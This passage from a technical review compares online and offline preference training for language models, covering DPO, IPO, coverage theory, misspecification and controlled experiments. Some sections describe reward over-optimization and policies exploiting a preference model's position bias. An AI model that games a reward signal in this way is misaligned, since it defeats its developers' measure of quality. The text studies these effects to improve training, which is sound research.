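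The gains on general chat were smaller. Song and colleagues trained the last four layers of Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback. The length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 26.0% before training, 28.4% after DPO and 30.7% after HyPO. On MT-Bench, a test of two-turn conversations scored out of 10, DPO lowered the average from 8.10 to 7.75. HyPO left it almost unchanged at 8.09, which looks more like avoiding damage than improving the model.

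HyPO still fell short of published PPO results on TL;DR. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that their theory may not explain every benefit of online training, and suggest that a learned reward function may generalize better.

### What stored comparisons imply about unseen responses

In the three-response example, comparing A with B gives no information about C. Real models are different because all responses share the same parameters. Suppose the policy can change a response's probability only through the number of sources it cites, and that A cites one source, B none and C two. Making A 50 times as likely as B then determines all three probabilities, and C gets 49%. If C cited no sources, it would get 0.04%. The labels are the same in both cases, but the features determine the probability of the unseen response. Whether 49% is a good outcome depends on whether judges prefer two sources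 to one.

Song and colleagues simulated both situations. They first gave each of 100 responses a vector of 16 features and generated 10,000 comparisons among 50 of them, leaving out the best response. DPO and the two-stage method both raised the probability of the unseen best response, while the average log-probability of the preferred responses in the data fell. Such a fall, which Lambert describes as common in DPO runs, can therefore be a good sign. Song and colleagues then removed the shared features and ran DPO on 500 unrelated responses, half of them absent from the data. DPO raised the average probability of the absent responses even though the data contained no information about their quality.

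A different penalty can also get more out of stored data. *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (2024) adds a chi-squared divergence to the KL divergence:

$$D_{\chi^2}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\sum_y \frac{\pi(y)^2}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y)} - 1\right)$$

Squaring the probabilities makes this penalty much harsher on rare responses that have become common. It is 0.45 for the A-heavy policy and 44.5 for the C-heavy one, a hundredfold difference, compared with a sevenfold difference in KL divergence. If one repeats the DPO derivation with the combined penalty, the implied reward becomes

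$$\beta\left[\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}} + \log\frac{\pi}{\pi_{\text{ref}}}\right]$$

The loss on the stored comparison is now 0.003 for the A-heavy policy and 0.018 for the C-heavy one. A policy can no longer reach a large implied gap as easily by making both stored responses rare, so training on the stored data favours the A-heavy policy without fresh samples. At least in this example, the failure came from DPO's loss rather than the stored data.

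### Coverage that improves during training

If no judge has compared A with C, a developer cannot learn how they compare by choosing a different loss. Kim and colleagues study the case where the true judge labels new pairs in every round.

Suppose C is the best response. Among 1,000 pairs from the reference policy, about 20 compare C with something else. If training on those labels raises C's probability to 10%, the next 1,000 pairs contain about 180 such comparisons, and at 50% they contain about 500. Each update makes the next batch more informative about the best responses. Kim and colleagues call this the coverage improvement principle, and it needs no deliberate exploration.

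They prove it for linear softmax policies, which have the form

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{\theta \cdot \phi(x,y)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the starting policy, $\phi$ is a fixed list of features for each response, like the number of sources above, and $r$ is the distance between the policy's parameters and those of the optimal policy. The coverage term $C(r)$ measures how much more the features vary among the optimal policy's responses than among the sampling policy's. It is the largest ratio of the two variances in any direction in feature space, for the worst sampling policy within distance $r$ of the optimal one.

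After one round of DPO on $n$ labelled pairs, the new distance satisfies roughly

$$r_{k+1}^2 \approx s\, C(r_k)$$

where $s$ is proportional to $1/n$. A shorter distance means better coverage, which shortens the next distance further. Kim and colleagues show that $C(r)$ is never more than $e^{2r}$. With that worst-case value, $s = 0.01$ and a starting distance of 3, five rounds bring the distance down to 2.0, 0.75, 0.21, 0.12 and 0.11. Five batches of the same size from the starting policy would leave it at 0.90. However, if each batch were a third as large, the bound after the first round would be 3.5, which is worse than the start. The argument therefore applies only above a minimum batch size.

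Kim and colleagues prove that learning from stored pairs drawn from the starting policy takes at least on the order of $C/\varepsilon^2$ labels in the worst case to get within $\varepsilon$ of the optimal parameters, where $C$ is the coverage term at the starting distance $R$. On-policy DPO needs on the order of $R^2/\varepsilon^2$ or $C\ln(R/\varepsilon)$ labels, whichever is larger. If we ignore constants and compare only how the error multiplies $C$, an error of 0.1 requires $100\,C$ labels offline and $2.3\,C$ on-policy.

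The term without $C$ matters too, as these figures for $R = 3$ show. They ignore constants, so only their relative sizes mean anything.

| Coverage term $C$ | Target error | Labels offline | Labels on-policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.1 | 100,000 | 3,400 |
| 1,000 | 0.01 | 10,000,000 | 90,000 |
| 5 | 0.1 | 500 | 900 |

When the starting policy already covers the optimal one well, as in the last row, the bounds no longer show an advantage for on-policy training. At very small errors, the advantage levels off at a factor of about $C/R^2$, because estimating a policy's parameters precisely takes many noisy labels even with perfect coverage.

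Kim and colleagues suggest that developers may benefit from large batches early, when coverage is poor, and late, when they need precision. Under an extra assumption about how fast coverage worsens with distance, they prove that intermediate batches can shrink from round to round without loss of accuracy.

### Replacing many rounds with designed data

Sampling from the reference policy is a poor way to choose which responses a judge should compare. If A, B and C share no features, the most informative simple choice is to sample each a third of the time. About 44% of pairs then compare C with another response, instead of 2% under the reference policy.

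Kim and colleagues generalize this with G-optimal design, a method from the statistics of experiments that chooses prompts and responses to minimize the largest uncertainty in the model's predictions. Their sampler draws half of each batch from this fixed design and half from the current policy, and two rounds of DPO are enough. The number of labels per round is on the order of $dR^2/\varepsilon^2$, where $d$ is the number of features. This no longer includes the coverage term, so a poor starting policy doesn't increase the number of labels needed.

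The developer can write the designed half of the second batch before training starts. The other half must come from the updated policy, so the developer still needs some fresh responses and labels. Still, in this theory, much of the benefit of many on-policy rounds comes from finding informative comparisons, and a good design provides them sooner.

Computing the design requires known features and a separate calculation over the possible responses to every prompt, which is infeasible for ordinary text. Kim and colleagues did not test this sampler on a language model. A developer might approximate it by adding responses from other models, and the lower bound does not rule this out. If the stored responses came from another model, that model's coverage replaces the starting policy's and could be better or worse.

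### How far the assumptions reach

Linear softmax policies have fixed features, whereas training changes a real model's internal features. Kim and colleagues also assume that the optimal policy belongs to the class being trained. Their bounds contain large constants, including a factor of $52e^{4\beta R}$, which is about 2,800 when rewards lie between −1 and 1. The theory describes how the number of labels needed grows, but a developer can't use it to calculate how many to buy.

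The assumption that the true judge labels every new batch matters more for the same-data puzzle, because it fails when a fixed reward model provides the labels. Kim and colleagues prove a related theorem about reward distillation, which trains the policy to match differences between reward-model scores. Learning is faster because the scores have no random label noise, but more rounds or samples can't reduce the error that comes from the reward model itself.

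The offline lower bound applies to every method that learns from labelled pairs sampled from the starting policy. This includes fitting a reward model to those pairs and then running PPO, however many fresh responses PPO samples. In this theory, PPO with a fixed reward model is therefore subject to the same bound as offline DPO. The coverage improvement principle explains why repeated labelling by the true judge helps, but it does not by itself explain why PPO and offline DPO can perform differently when trained on the same data.

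Their experiments fit this reading. On TL;DR, a 6.9-billion-parameter reward model served as the judge and labelled responses from a 1.4-billion-parameter policy. On-policy DPO kept improving over five rounds, while DPO on the first round's pairs levelled off and then got worse. But the on-policy run received five times as many pairs labelled by the reward model. The experiment therefore supports the principle but does not show that fresh responses help when the underlying preference data stays the same.

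### When the reward model or the policy is too limited

What the models can represent might instead explain the puzzle. In *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning*, Shi, Song and colleagues (2025) assume that each method has unlimited labelled pairs and perfect optimization, then ask what happens if a model is misspecified, meaning it cannot express the function it is supposed to learn. They consider cases where the reward model cannot express the true reward, the policy cannot express the optimal policy, or both.

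| | Reward model can express the true reward | Reward model cannot express it |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy can be optimal** | DPO and the two-stage method tie | DPO does as well or better |
| **Policy cannot be optimal** | The two-stage method does as well or better, even against online DPO | Either can win; with identical limits they tie, and online DPO can beat both |

Another three-response example shows why a limited policy hurts DPO. A and B each have a reward of 1, C has a reward of 0, and the reference policy gives all three the same probability. The trained policy must give C the geometric mean of A's and B's probabilities, so it can make C rare only by making A or B rare too. A sensible solution is to answer A nearly every time. With $\beta = 0.1$, this scores 0.89 on the KL-regularized objective, compared with 0.67 for the reference policy.

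The two-stage method finds that solution because its reward model learns that A and B are good, and policy training then looks for the best policy available. DPO stays at equal probabilities because the judge splits evenly between A and B, which pushes their probabilities together, and the comparisons with C cancel out. Moving toward A improves the fit to one set of those comparisons and worsens it for the other.

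Online DPO still fails here with fresh responses and fresh labels from the true judge. When the policy gives the responses equal probabilities, new samples contain the same mix of responses, and new labels lead back to the same policy. Shi and colleagues prove that this remains true with a sampler designed to make online DPO approximate the KL-regularized objective. Kim and colleagues exclude this failure by assuming that the policy can be optimal.

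If the reward model has the limitation instead, the result reverses. A linear reward model that must score C halfway between A and B gives all three the same score. The second stage then has no reward differences to train on, while DPO with an unrestricted policy recovers the optimum.

If both models have the same limits, DPO and the two-stage method perform equally well. This extends Swamy and colleagues' equivalence result to models that are equally wrong. Online DPO can then do better because a limited model can't fit the judge's preferences everywhere, and online DPO fits them on the responses the current policy is likely to produce. But online DPO also gets new labels in this comparison, while the reward model learns only from pairs generated by the reference policy.

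Shi and colleagues argue that the policy has a harder task than the reward model, which suggests that limits on the policy are more common. A reward model has to score a finished response, but a policy must choose each token according to the rewards of all the responses that could follow. This argument is close to Swamy and colleagues' explanation that good answers are easier to recognize than to write.

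Experiments tested these predictions with GPT-2-large, a 774-million-parameter model, using another model's scores as the true reward. Freezing the first half of the policy limited it, and training only the last block and output layer limited the reward model. The two-stage method beat online DPO when the policy was limited and the reward model was perfect, but online DPO did better when the reward model was limited. The "perfect" reward model was the same model that supplied the true reward, so the two-stage method in that case had access to true scores throughout and was not restricted to old comparisons.

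Even without misspecification, a reward model can need fewer comparisons than DPO. Shi and colleagues construct a two-token task in which the true reward depends on only $k$ of $d$ features. A reward model can exploit this sparsity, with an estimation error on the order of $(k \log d)/n$ after $n$ comparisons. DPO's error is at least on the order of $d/n$, because the policy must learn a mixture of the reward and the reference policy's behavior, and that mixture involves every feature. If 50 of 1,000 features matter, the reward model would need about a third as many comparisons, ignoring constants.

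This could explain the same-data puzzle without fresh labels, but the proof is narrow. The reward model achieves the faster rate only with an estimator that searches for the few relevant features, which is computationally hard and isn't how developers train reward models. Shi and colleagues also analyse an efficient alternative, but its guarantee is no better than DPO's lower bound when the dataset is large enough for that bound to apply.

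Their experiments with ordinary training showed a similar pattern. They trained GPT-2-large on 1,000 to 9,000 comparisons from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset that separately labels which answer is better and which is safer. With both labels, a conventional reward model learned more from small samples than DPO's implied reward did.

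## Controlled tests of why online training does better

A proof can show that an explanation for the online advantage is possible, but not that it matters in a training run. In May 2024, Tang and colleagues at Google DeepMind measured the gap between online and offline training in controlled experiments, then tested five explanations for it. Their study is probably still the most detailed attempt to explain the gap, although its models are now old and some of its results are less clear-cut than they appear in the abstract.

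### A simulated judge and a single loss

Tracking a policy's true quality throughout training takes far more judgments than most researchers can buy from human raters. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, avoided this cost by letting a fixed reward model play the part of the humans. Tang and colleagues adapted their design:

1. Train an 11-billion-parameter model on a public dataset of human comparisons. This model is the simulated judge.
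2. Replace the human labels in the dataset with the simulated judge's labels.
3. For the offline runs, train a 770-million-parameter policy directly on the relabelled pairs.
4. For the online runs, train a 770-million-parameter preference model on the same relabelled pairs. At each step, sample pairs of responses from the current policy, label them with the preference model, and train the policy on them.

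The preference model serves as a reward model, but it reads both responses together and estimates which is better. Online policies can exploit its position bias, so the team ran it on each pair of responses in both orders.

The online runs had new responses and a separate preference model but no new labels from the true judge, so they reproduce the same-data puzzle. The experiments used four datasets: OpenAI's summarization comparisons, Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons, and votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers.

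Both kinds of run used identity preference optimization (IPO), a close relative of DPO. For each pair, let $\rho$ be the log-probability that the chosen response has gained since the start of training, minus the log-probability that the rejected response has gained. The IPO loss is

$$\left(\beta\rho - \tfrac{1}{2}\right)^2$$

It is lowest at $\rho = 1/(2\beta)$. With $\beta = 0.1$, the target is 5, so the odds of the chosen response over the rejected one should grow 148-fold and then stop. DPO's loss has no such stopping point. (The paper's main text prints the target as $\beta/2$, but the general formula in its appendix gives the version used here.)

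Tuning is unlikely to explain an online advantage in this study. The online runs used one configuration, which earlier work had tuned on the summarization task. For the offline runs, the team tried three learning rates, three values of $\beta$ and up to five times as many training steps, and pooled the results.

The team also used the simulated judge to measure win rates, on 2,048 training prompts, against a strong opponent that had trained online with the same judge's labels. They treated KL divergence from the starting policy as a budget and plotted win rate against it, so that a method wouldn't look better just because it had moved the policy further.

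### Over-optimization with and without a reward model

On all four datasets, the win rate first rose and then fell as the policy's KL divergence from its starting point increased. This is over-optimization, in which the policy keeps improving on its training signal while its quality, as measured by the true judge, declines. Online training generally had a higher win rate at the same KL divergence and reached a higher peak on every dataset. The difference was larger for summarization and helpfulness than for harmlessness and the Arena data.

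In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found the same rise and fall in purely offline training. They trained Pythia models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters on TL;DR with DPO, IPO and a third loss from the same family. When regularization was weak, most runs reached their best win rate within the first quarter of the data. The smallest model over-optimized almost immediately, while the largest was more resistant, especially with IPO.

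Gao and colleagues had fitted a formula to the equivalent curves for reinforcement learning, and it also described these offline runs well:

$$R(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$$

Here $R$ is quality, and $a$ and $b$ are constants fitted to the data. Quality peaks at $d = e^{a/b - 1}$ and then declines. The similarity is a little surprising, because offline DPO has no separate reward model whose mistakes the policy could exploit. Rafailov and colleagues attribute the decline to the loss, which leaves too much undetermined. The A-heavy and C-heavy policies illustrated this weakness earlier.

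### Replaying online data out of order

Tang and colleagues first tested whether data coverage explains why online training does better. An online policy changes as it trains, so its responses may be more varied than those in a stored dataset. They saved every pair from an online run, along with its label, for a total of 128,000 pairs (32 in each of 4,000 steps).

Training on these pairs in their original order, from the same starting model, should reproduce the online run, because the policy receives the same updates. The team confirmed that it did, apart from small numerical differences. They then shuffled the pairs and trained on them again.

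| Run | Who wrote the responses | Who labelled them | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online | The current policy | Preference model | As generated |
| Shuffled replay | Earlier and later versions of the online policy | Preference model | Random |
| Offline | The stored dataset's sources | Simulated judge | Random |

Overall, shuffled replay did little better than ordinary offline training, even though it used the same responses and labels as the online run. The order must therefore have made the difference. The result counts against the idea that either variety or the preference model's labels are enough to match online training, because the shuffled run had both.

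The comparison between shuffled replay and offline training is harder to interpret because both the responses and the labels differed. Shuffled replay had more relevant responses, but its labels came from the smaller preference model, which makes mistakes, while the offline run's labels came directly from the simulated judge. The more relevant responses may have helped shuffled replay, and the worse labels may have offset some of the gain.

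On the Arena data, shuffled replay came much closer to matching online training than it did on the other datasets. Partial shuffling made almost no difference in small amounts, but beyond some point performance dropped sharply. So the responses need to come from a fairly recent policy, but not necessarily the current one.

These results are compatible with Kim and colleagues' coverage improvement principle, because late batches in online training cover good responses best, and shuffling removes that difference by giving every batch the same mixture on average.

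Tang and colleagues took the idea for this experiment from reinforcement learning, and their plots label the shuffled runs "tandem". The label can mislead, because shuffled replay is closer to what *Offline vs. Online Learning in Model-based RL* (2025) calls passive learning, in which an agent draws at random from another agent's finished collection of data. In that paper, a tandem agent receives the data in its original order.

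### Training on better responses

Tang and colleagues also tested whether offline training does worse because the stored responses are too poor to learn from. They had the final online policies, which had high win rates, write both responses for every prompt. The simulated judge labelled the new pairs, and the team trained offline policies on them for 20,000 steps. These offline policies were barely better than the starting model and much worse than the policies that had written the data.

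The team presents this as a conflict with theory. In theory, IPO's best policy is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{p(y)/\beta}$, where $p(y)$ is the probability that response $y$ beats a response from the policy that generated the data. They take this to mean that IPO should improve on the policy that generated the data.

But the formula guarantees a win rate of only $0.5 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$ against the policy that generated the data, where KL is that policy's divergence from the starting model. The best policy maximizes its win rate minus $\beta$ times its own KL divergence from the starting model. An exact copy of the data-generating policy would win half the time and score $0.5 - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}$, so the best policy must score at least that much. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a KL divergence of 5, the guaranteed win rate is zero.

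The failure is still surprising because the responses were better and the labels were accurate. Tang and colleagues suggest that the theory does not hold because it assumes any response could appear in the data, whereas a strong policy's responses cover only a small part of what the starting model might write.

A newer experiment supports the same conclusion. In *CroCo* (2026), DPO on responses from aya-3B, a smaller model, improved EuroLLM-9B by at most 1.7 points and often not at all. DPO on EuroLLM-9B's own responses improved it in 10 of 14 settings. *CroCo* attributes the difference to the source of the responses rather than their quality. That may be right, but changing the source probably changed the quality too.

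Response quality does matter in other settings. Pan and colleagues, for example, got large gains by improving the chosen response. The responses in Tang and colleagues' test were better but unlike what the starting model usually wrote.

### Good classifiers and good writers

DPO and IPO train a policy to classify preference pairs, so online training might do better simply because its separate preference model classifies them more accurately than an offline policy does.

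The preference models reached about 70% to 90% accuracy on the training pairs, while offline policies peaked at about 70%. This may partly be because the preference model reads both responses together, whereas the implied reward depends on each response's own probability. The preference model was also more accurate on the online policy's responses, but its accuracy declined as the policy drifted away from the stored data, which helps explain why online training also over-optimizes eventually.

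However, among the offline runs, Tang and colleagues found little correlation between a policy's accuracy in classifying the stored pairs and its win rate. The online policies won more often even though their accuracy on those pairs stayed slightly below 50%. No policy could classify its own responses significantly better than chance, although a theoretically optimal policy would classify them perfectly under the Bradley-Terry model.

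A policy can rank two responses correctly without ever generating either. Suppose the starting model gives both a probability of $10^{-40}$, and training lowers the chosen one to $10^{-45}$ and the rejected one to $10^{-50}$. The policy now ranks the pair correctly by a wide margin, but users will see no difference, except perhaps in the responses that gained the lost probability. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) objects to ranking accuracy in general because the metric doesn't account for how likely the model is to produce the responses.

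In online training, as each update shifts the policy toward the preferred responses, it starts generating different ones, and the next batch compares those. The policy therefore never trains on one fixed set for long, but each comparison is between responses it might produce.

The "little correlation" between ranking accuracy and win rate may reflect two opposite trends at different stages of training. In *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings*, Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) tracked a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model through DPO. Ranking accuracy and win rate rose together while the model was close to its starting point. Later, accuracy kept rising but the win rate fell, even though the loss on held-out pairs was still improving. An average over the whole run could easily show no relationship.

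The two studies define accuracy differently. Tang and colleagues check which response gained more probability relative to the starting model, while Chen and colleagues check which has the higher probability outright. The second test is much harder to pass. If the starting model makes the rejected response 1,000 times as likely as the chosen one, a model that reaches IPO's target of a 148-fold shift toward the chosen response still makes the rejected one almost 7 times as likely.

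DPO rarely corrected a model's initial ranking errors. When its loss on held-out pairs was lowest, Chen and colleagues' model had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs it initially ranked wrongly. Several released models, including ones trained with DPO, ranked fewer than 60% of pairs correctly on common datasets.

In the over-optimization study, Rafailov and colleagues used the relative measure and reached the same conclusion as Tang and colleagues. Larger models trained with IPO had higher accuracy and higher win rates, but among models of the same size, neither accuracy nor training loss predicted win rate. A developer therefore can't use accuracy on stored pairs to choose the best offline checkpoint and has to judge new responses from each checkpoint.

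### Why chosen responses lose probability

Tang and colleagues found that the stored chosen responses became less probable in every type of run, and that the decline was steepest offline. Offline preference training therefore does not act like supervised fine-tuning on the chosen responses, with the rejected ones as examples of what to avoid.

Rafailov and colleagues explain why a decline is natural when the starting model has already trained on the chosen responses. If these resemble samples from the starting model, their average change in log-probability is approximately

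$$-\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi_\theta)$$

This can't be positive, and it falls as the policy moves away from the starting model. Any other policy must, on average, give the starting model's typical responses less probability than the starting model does.

The argument changes slightly for Tang and colleagues' experiment, because their starting model had trained on both responses in each pair. The average change in log-probability over both responses is then approximately $-D$, where $D$ is the KL divergence above. If the average margin between chosen and rejected responses is $\rho$, the log-probabilities of chosen responses change by about $-D + \rho/2$ and those of rejected responses by about $-D - \rho/2$. With $D = 3$ and $\rho = 2$, they fall by about 2 for chosen responses and 4 for rejected ones, so the policy classifies the pairs better even though both responses become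 less likely.

The chosen responses can lose probability while the model improves, as in Song and colleagues' simulation. In Rafailov and colleagues' runs, win rates first rose as this probability fell, and got worse only after it had fallen further. Online training also samples from the responses that gain the lost probability, so the preference model can reject the bad ones.

### Removing the contrast from the loss

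To test whether IPO itself caused the gap, Tang and colleagues replaced it with a simpler loss called "Best-of-2". This loss raises the probability of the better response in each pair, as in supervised fine-tuning, without pushing down the probability of the other response.

Online training still did better on two datasets, so a contrastive loss is not the whole explanation. On the Arena data there was little difference, and offline training was slightly ahead at high KL divergence.

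With the best-of-2 loss, unlike before, the shuffled replay matched online training quite well over the range of KL divergence that the runs reached. Training on responses from the online run was apparently enough, regardless of their order. For this loss, coverage explains most of the gap, despite the abstract's statement that it "cannot convincingly explain" the gap.

IPO's regularization offers a possible reason for the difference. Multiplying out the IPO loss gives

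$$\beta^2\rho^2 - \beta\rho + \tfrac{1}{4}$$

The middle term rewards a larger margin, and the squared term restrains the policy. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* points out that the squared term pushes in the same direction as a KL penalty when the pairs come from the current policy, but not when they come from an older one. In the earlier three-response example, the stored A–B comparison gives the A-heavy and C-heavy policies the same squared term, although the C-heavy policy has drifted much further.

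Shuffling would thus weaken the term that restrains the policy in IPO, whereas best-of-2 has no such term. This explanation fits both shuffled results, but no experiment has tested it directly.

A later study, *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning* (2025), found that the effects of DPO's updates changed in similar ways during online and offline training. It splits the updates into a part that raises the probability of chosen responses and a part that lowers the probability of rejected ones. In experiments with Qwen3-1.7B, the raising part at first moved the policy toward its eventual endpoint, while the lowering part worked against that movement. In the online run, the lowering part began to help by step 120, and the raising part began to hinder at step 150. The offline run went through a similar reversal.

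### Larger policies

The final explanation was that larger models might not need online data. To test this, Tang and colleagues repeated the experiment with policies of 3 billion and 11 billion parameters, keeping the 770-million-parameter preference model. They compared online and offline runs at the 90th percentile of win rates rather than by the single best result.

As policy size increased, the gap between online and offline training narrowed slowly but did not close. The gap between online training and shuffled replay narrowed much more on two of the three datasets compared, but the results on the third, Arena, were unclear. Larger policies seem better at using relevant responses in any order, so coverage may explain more of the online-offline gap for them than for the small policies in the main experiments.

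These runs differed in more than size. To save compute, the team used smaller batches and fewer steps for the larger policies. The smallest policy had also gone through three to four passes of supervised fine-tuning, the 3-billion-parameter policy about one, and the largest half a pass. The preference model stayed small, which limited how much a larger online policy could gain. The team expects a better preference model to widen the gap again.

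### Which stored pairs worked best

Tang and colleagues then looked for a better offline dataset. They built three new ones by sampling from the starting model and from online policies after 800 and 4,000 steps. The simulated judge labelled all the pairs.

| Source of the two responses | Near the starting model | Offline result |
|---|---|---|
| Original stored pairs | Both, approximately | Among the best |
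| Starting model and 800-step policy | One | Among the best |
| 800-step and 4,000-step policies | Neither | Worse |
| 4,000-step policy, twice | Neither | Barely better than the starting model |

Pairs helped most when at least one response came from the starting model. The team compares this to the first stage of online training, in which the policy can at least make one solid improvement on its own responses. A large difference in quality between the two responses did not help by itself, as the pairs from the 800-step and 4,000-step policies show.

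The heading for this experiment is "Making the dataset more on-policy improves offline learning". That is true in comparison with the two weaker datasets, but neither of the better ones clearly beat the other. The pairs from the starting model and the 800-step policy did only about as well as the original data, even though they had more contrast and new labels from the true judge.

The starting model's supervised fine-tuning had used both responses from every stored pair, pooled across the four datasets. This probably explains the result, because it made the original pairs close to on-policy before preference training began. In Guo and colleagues' terms, the initial shift was small, so most of the measured gap must come from the gradual shift during training.

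The initial shift can be large with public datasets, so fresh samples from the developer's own starting model could help more than they did here.

### Later tests on newer models

Tang and colleagues used T5, a family of models that predates modern chatbots, and trained it on responses of at most 128 tokens. They acknowledge that stronger models might give different results. The following studies each test part of the argument on newer models, though none repeats the shuffled replay.

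The importance-sampling paper uses a similar simulated judge with Llama-3.2-3B. Its remedy for the faulty regularization is to multiply the loss for each stored pair by

$$w = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} \cdot \frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}$$

with a cap to prevent extreme values. Pairs that the current policy is more likely to write count for more, so the stored data imitate fresh samples. With weak regularization, ordinary DPO peaked after 30% to 40% of the data and then declined. The weighted version kept improving or levelled off, at a much lower KL divergence. On Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, GPT-4 preferred its responses to the dataset's chosen ones 74.0% of the time, compared with 71.1% for DPO.

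The weights work partly by nearly stopping training on some pairs. In the three-response example, the A–B pair has a weight of 0.08 under the A-heavy policy and 0.0002 under the C-heavy one. The C-heavy policy therefore learns very little from the pair, but nothing corrects its drift. The main experiments did not include an online run, so they don't show how much of the gap this method closes.

Liu, Muennighoff and Ethayarajh (2025), in *Humanline*, offer a more direct challenge. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on UltraFeedback prompts, with the same reward model labelling stored responses from other models and fresh ones from the policy. Online training achieved 1.3 to 1.6 times the win rate of offline training on AlpacaEval 2. They then made two changes to the offline loss:

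- After computing the loss at each step, they copied the policy's weights into the reference model, so that the next step measured only the most recent change.
- They limited the ratio between the policy's and the reference model's probability for each token to between 0.22 and 4.48.

With these changes, training on the same stored pairs matched online training for DPO and two other methods. One of these was group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a simpler variant of PPO that scores each response against others for the same prompt. Copying the weights produced most of the gain, but the limits were needed to close the gap completely. For GRPO, the new offline version trained over six times as fast as the online one.

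Liu and colleagues derive the changes from prospect theory, a psychological account of how people misjudge probabilities. They argue that training should favour responses in proportion to how likely people perceive them to be. Their results show that the changes work, but are weaker evidence that prospect theory explains why. Measuring change from a recent reference model may help simply because it keeps the policy where DPO's regularization is reliable.

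The method did significantly worse when the team trained on the quarter of the data to which the starting model assigned the lowest probability, where the typical probability per token was between about 36% and 70%. This agrees with Tang and colleagues' finding that stored responses should be close to what the starting model would produce. But it contradicts their broader conclusion that on-policy learning is a "fundamental necessity", which seems to hold only for losses like those they tested.

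The gap also depends on the task. In *SIMPLEMIX*, DPO on responses from the starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, beat DPO on other models' responses by 5.7 percentage points in mathematics and 7.0 in coding, but lost by 2.9 points in creative writing and 3.3 in personal recommendations. Tang and colleagues had no mathematics or coding dataset, so their results may understate the advantage in those two areas.

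The gap disappeared in a narrower application. *Search-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Component Query Understanding in Roblox Game Search* (2026) trained Qwen3.5-4B to interpret searches on Roblox, a gaming platform. It compared GRPO, which sampled new outputs at every step, with a version of DPO that used outputs from the fixed starting model. The two performed equally well with a single reward based on the final search results, but GRPO became unstable when the reward combined several components. The study is weak evidence about chatbots, because search results measure success much more directly than a learned model of human taste does.

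## Experiments that separate the reward model from fresh sampling

In most comparisons of online and offline training, the online run differs from offline DPO in two ways. It trains on new responses, and it uses a separate reward model to label them. Researchers can measure how much each contributes by adding the reward model without new responses, or new responses without the reward model.

### One ingredient at a time

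Zhang did both with a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and single-turn conversations from Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness dataset. The simulated judge, a reward model built on Mistral-7B, labelled the stored pairs and later scored the trained policies. Training used a separate, weaker reward model that started from the same fine-tuned checkpoint as the policy. It learned only from the stored pairs, so every method had the same preference data.

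The figures below are again averages of the win rates against the starting model and against the dataset's chosen responses.

| | Stored responses only | Fresh responses in three rounds |
|---|---|---|
| No separate reward model | 63.3% (offline DPO) | 66.8% (iterative DPO, labelled by the policy's implied reward) |
| Separate reward model | 68.0% (DP3O) | 72.7% (iterative DPO) |

The reward model alone added 4.7 points, fresh responses alone added 3.5, and the two together added 9.4. Neither explains the whole gap, and their effects are roughly additive. The difference between 3.5 and 4.7 is too small to show which helps more, since sampling error on 2,500 test prompts is already about a point.

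DP3O, the relabelling method described earlier, thus closed about half the gap, although the paper's abstract calls its performance "comparable" to that of iterative DPO. That word fits best for win rate against the starting model, where DP3O closed about 70% of the gap. The method closed 40% of the gap in win rate against the dataset's chosen responses and a third of the gap in average true reward.

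With 4,700 training prompts in batches of 64, each method made only about 73 updates, and iterative DPO was still improving in its last round. A longer run could change how much each ingredient contributes.

In ordinary DPO, widening the implied reward gap always lowers the loss, but with DP3O's soft labels it does so only up to a point. With a target probability of 80%, the loss is lowest at a gap of $\log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39$ and rises if the gap widens further.

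Two DPO variants that soften every label by the same amount scored 54.7% and 58.3%, below ordinary DPO, so softening the labels isn't enough by itself. A method that matches the reward model's score differences instead of its probabilities reached 64.6%. DP3O also did worse when the probabilities came from a DPO policy's implied reward. The benefit seems to come from a separate model's estimate of which pairs are close and which are clear. Soft labels also helped with fresh responses, raising iterative DPO from 72.7% to 74.3%.

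The gains were smaller on larger models trained on UltraFeedback. With Mistral-7B, DP3O's length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval 2 was 17.6%, compared with 15.1% for DPO. With Llama-3-8B, it was 19.3%, compared with 18.2%. The two methods tied on MT-Bench. Zhang took the baseline results from an earlier paper, so small differences in training or evaluation could account for some of the gains.

### Why a reward can be easier to learn than a policy

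A separate reward model contains no preference information beyond what is in the stored pairs. Swamy and colleagues argue that it can still make better use of those pairs, because judging a response is often simpler than writing one. They call this difference the generation-verification gap.

Suppose a response consists of ten digits, each 0 or 1, and earns a reward of 2 if exactly five are 1s and 0 otherwise. A judge only has to count the 1s in the finished response, while a policy has to choose each digit before the later ones are written. If four of the first six digits are 1s, the last four must contain exactly one more. Writing a 1 next leaves one successful ending out of eight, and writing a 0 leaves three out of eight. With $\beta = 1$ and a reference policy that picks digits at random, the best policy writes a 1 here with a probability of 35%. The policy also needs the right probability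 for every other sequence of earlier digits.

DPO has to learn these odds directly from the comparisons, because its implied reward is a sum of token log-probabilities. In the two-stage method, the reward model learns the counting rule, and the policy then learns the odds through training that takes a lot of computation but no further labels.

Reward models and policies usually share an architecture, so a reward model can in principle represent functions as complicated as any policy. Swamy and colleagues therefore also assume that neural networks learn simple functions from fewer examples than complicated ones, and they cite several lines of research on deep learning that support this. If the true reward is simple, the reward model should then need relatively few comparisons to approximate it well.

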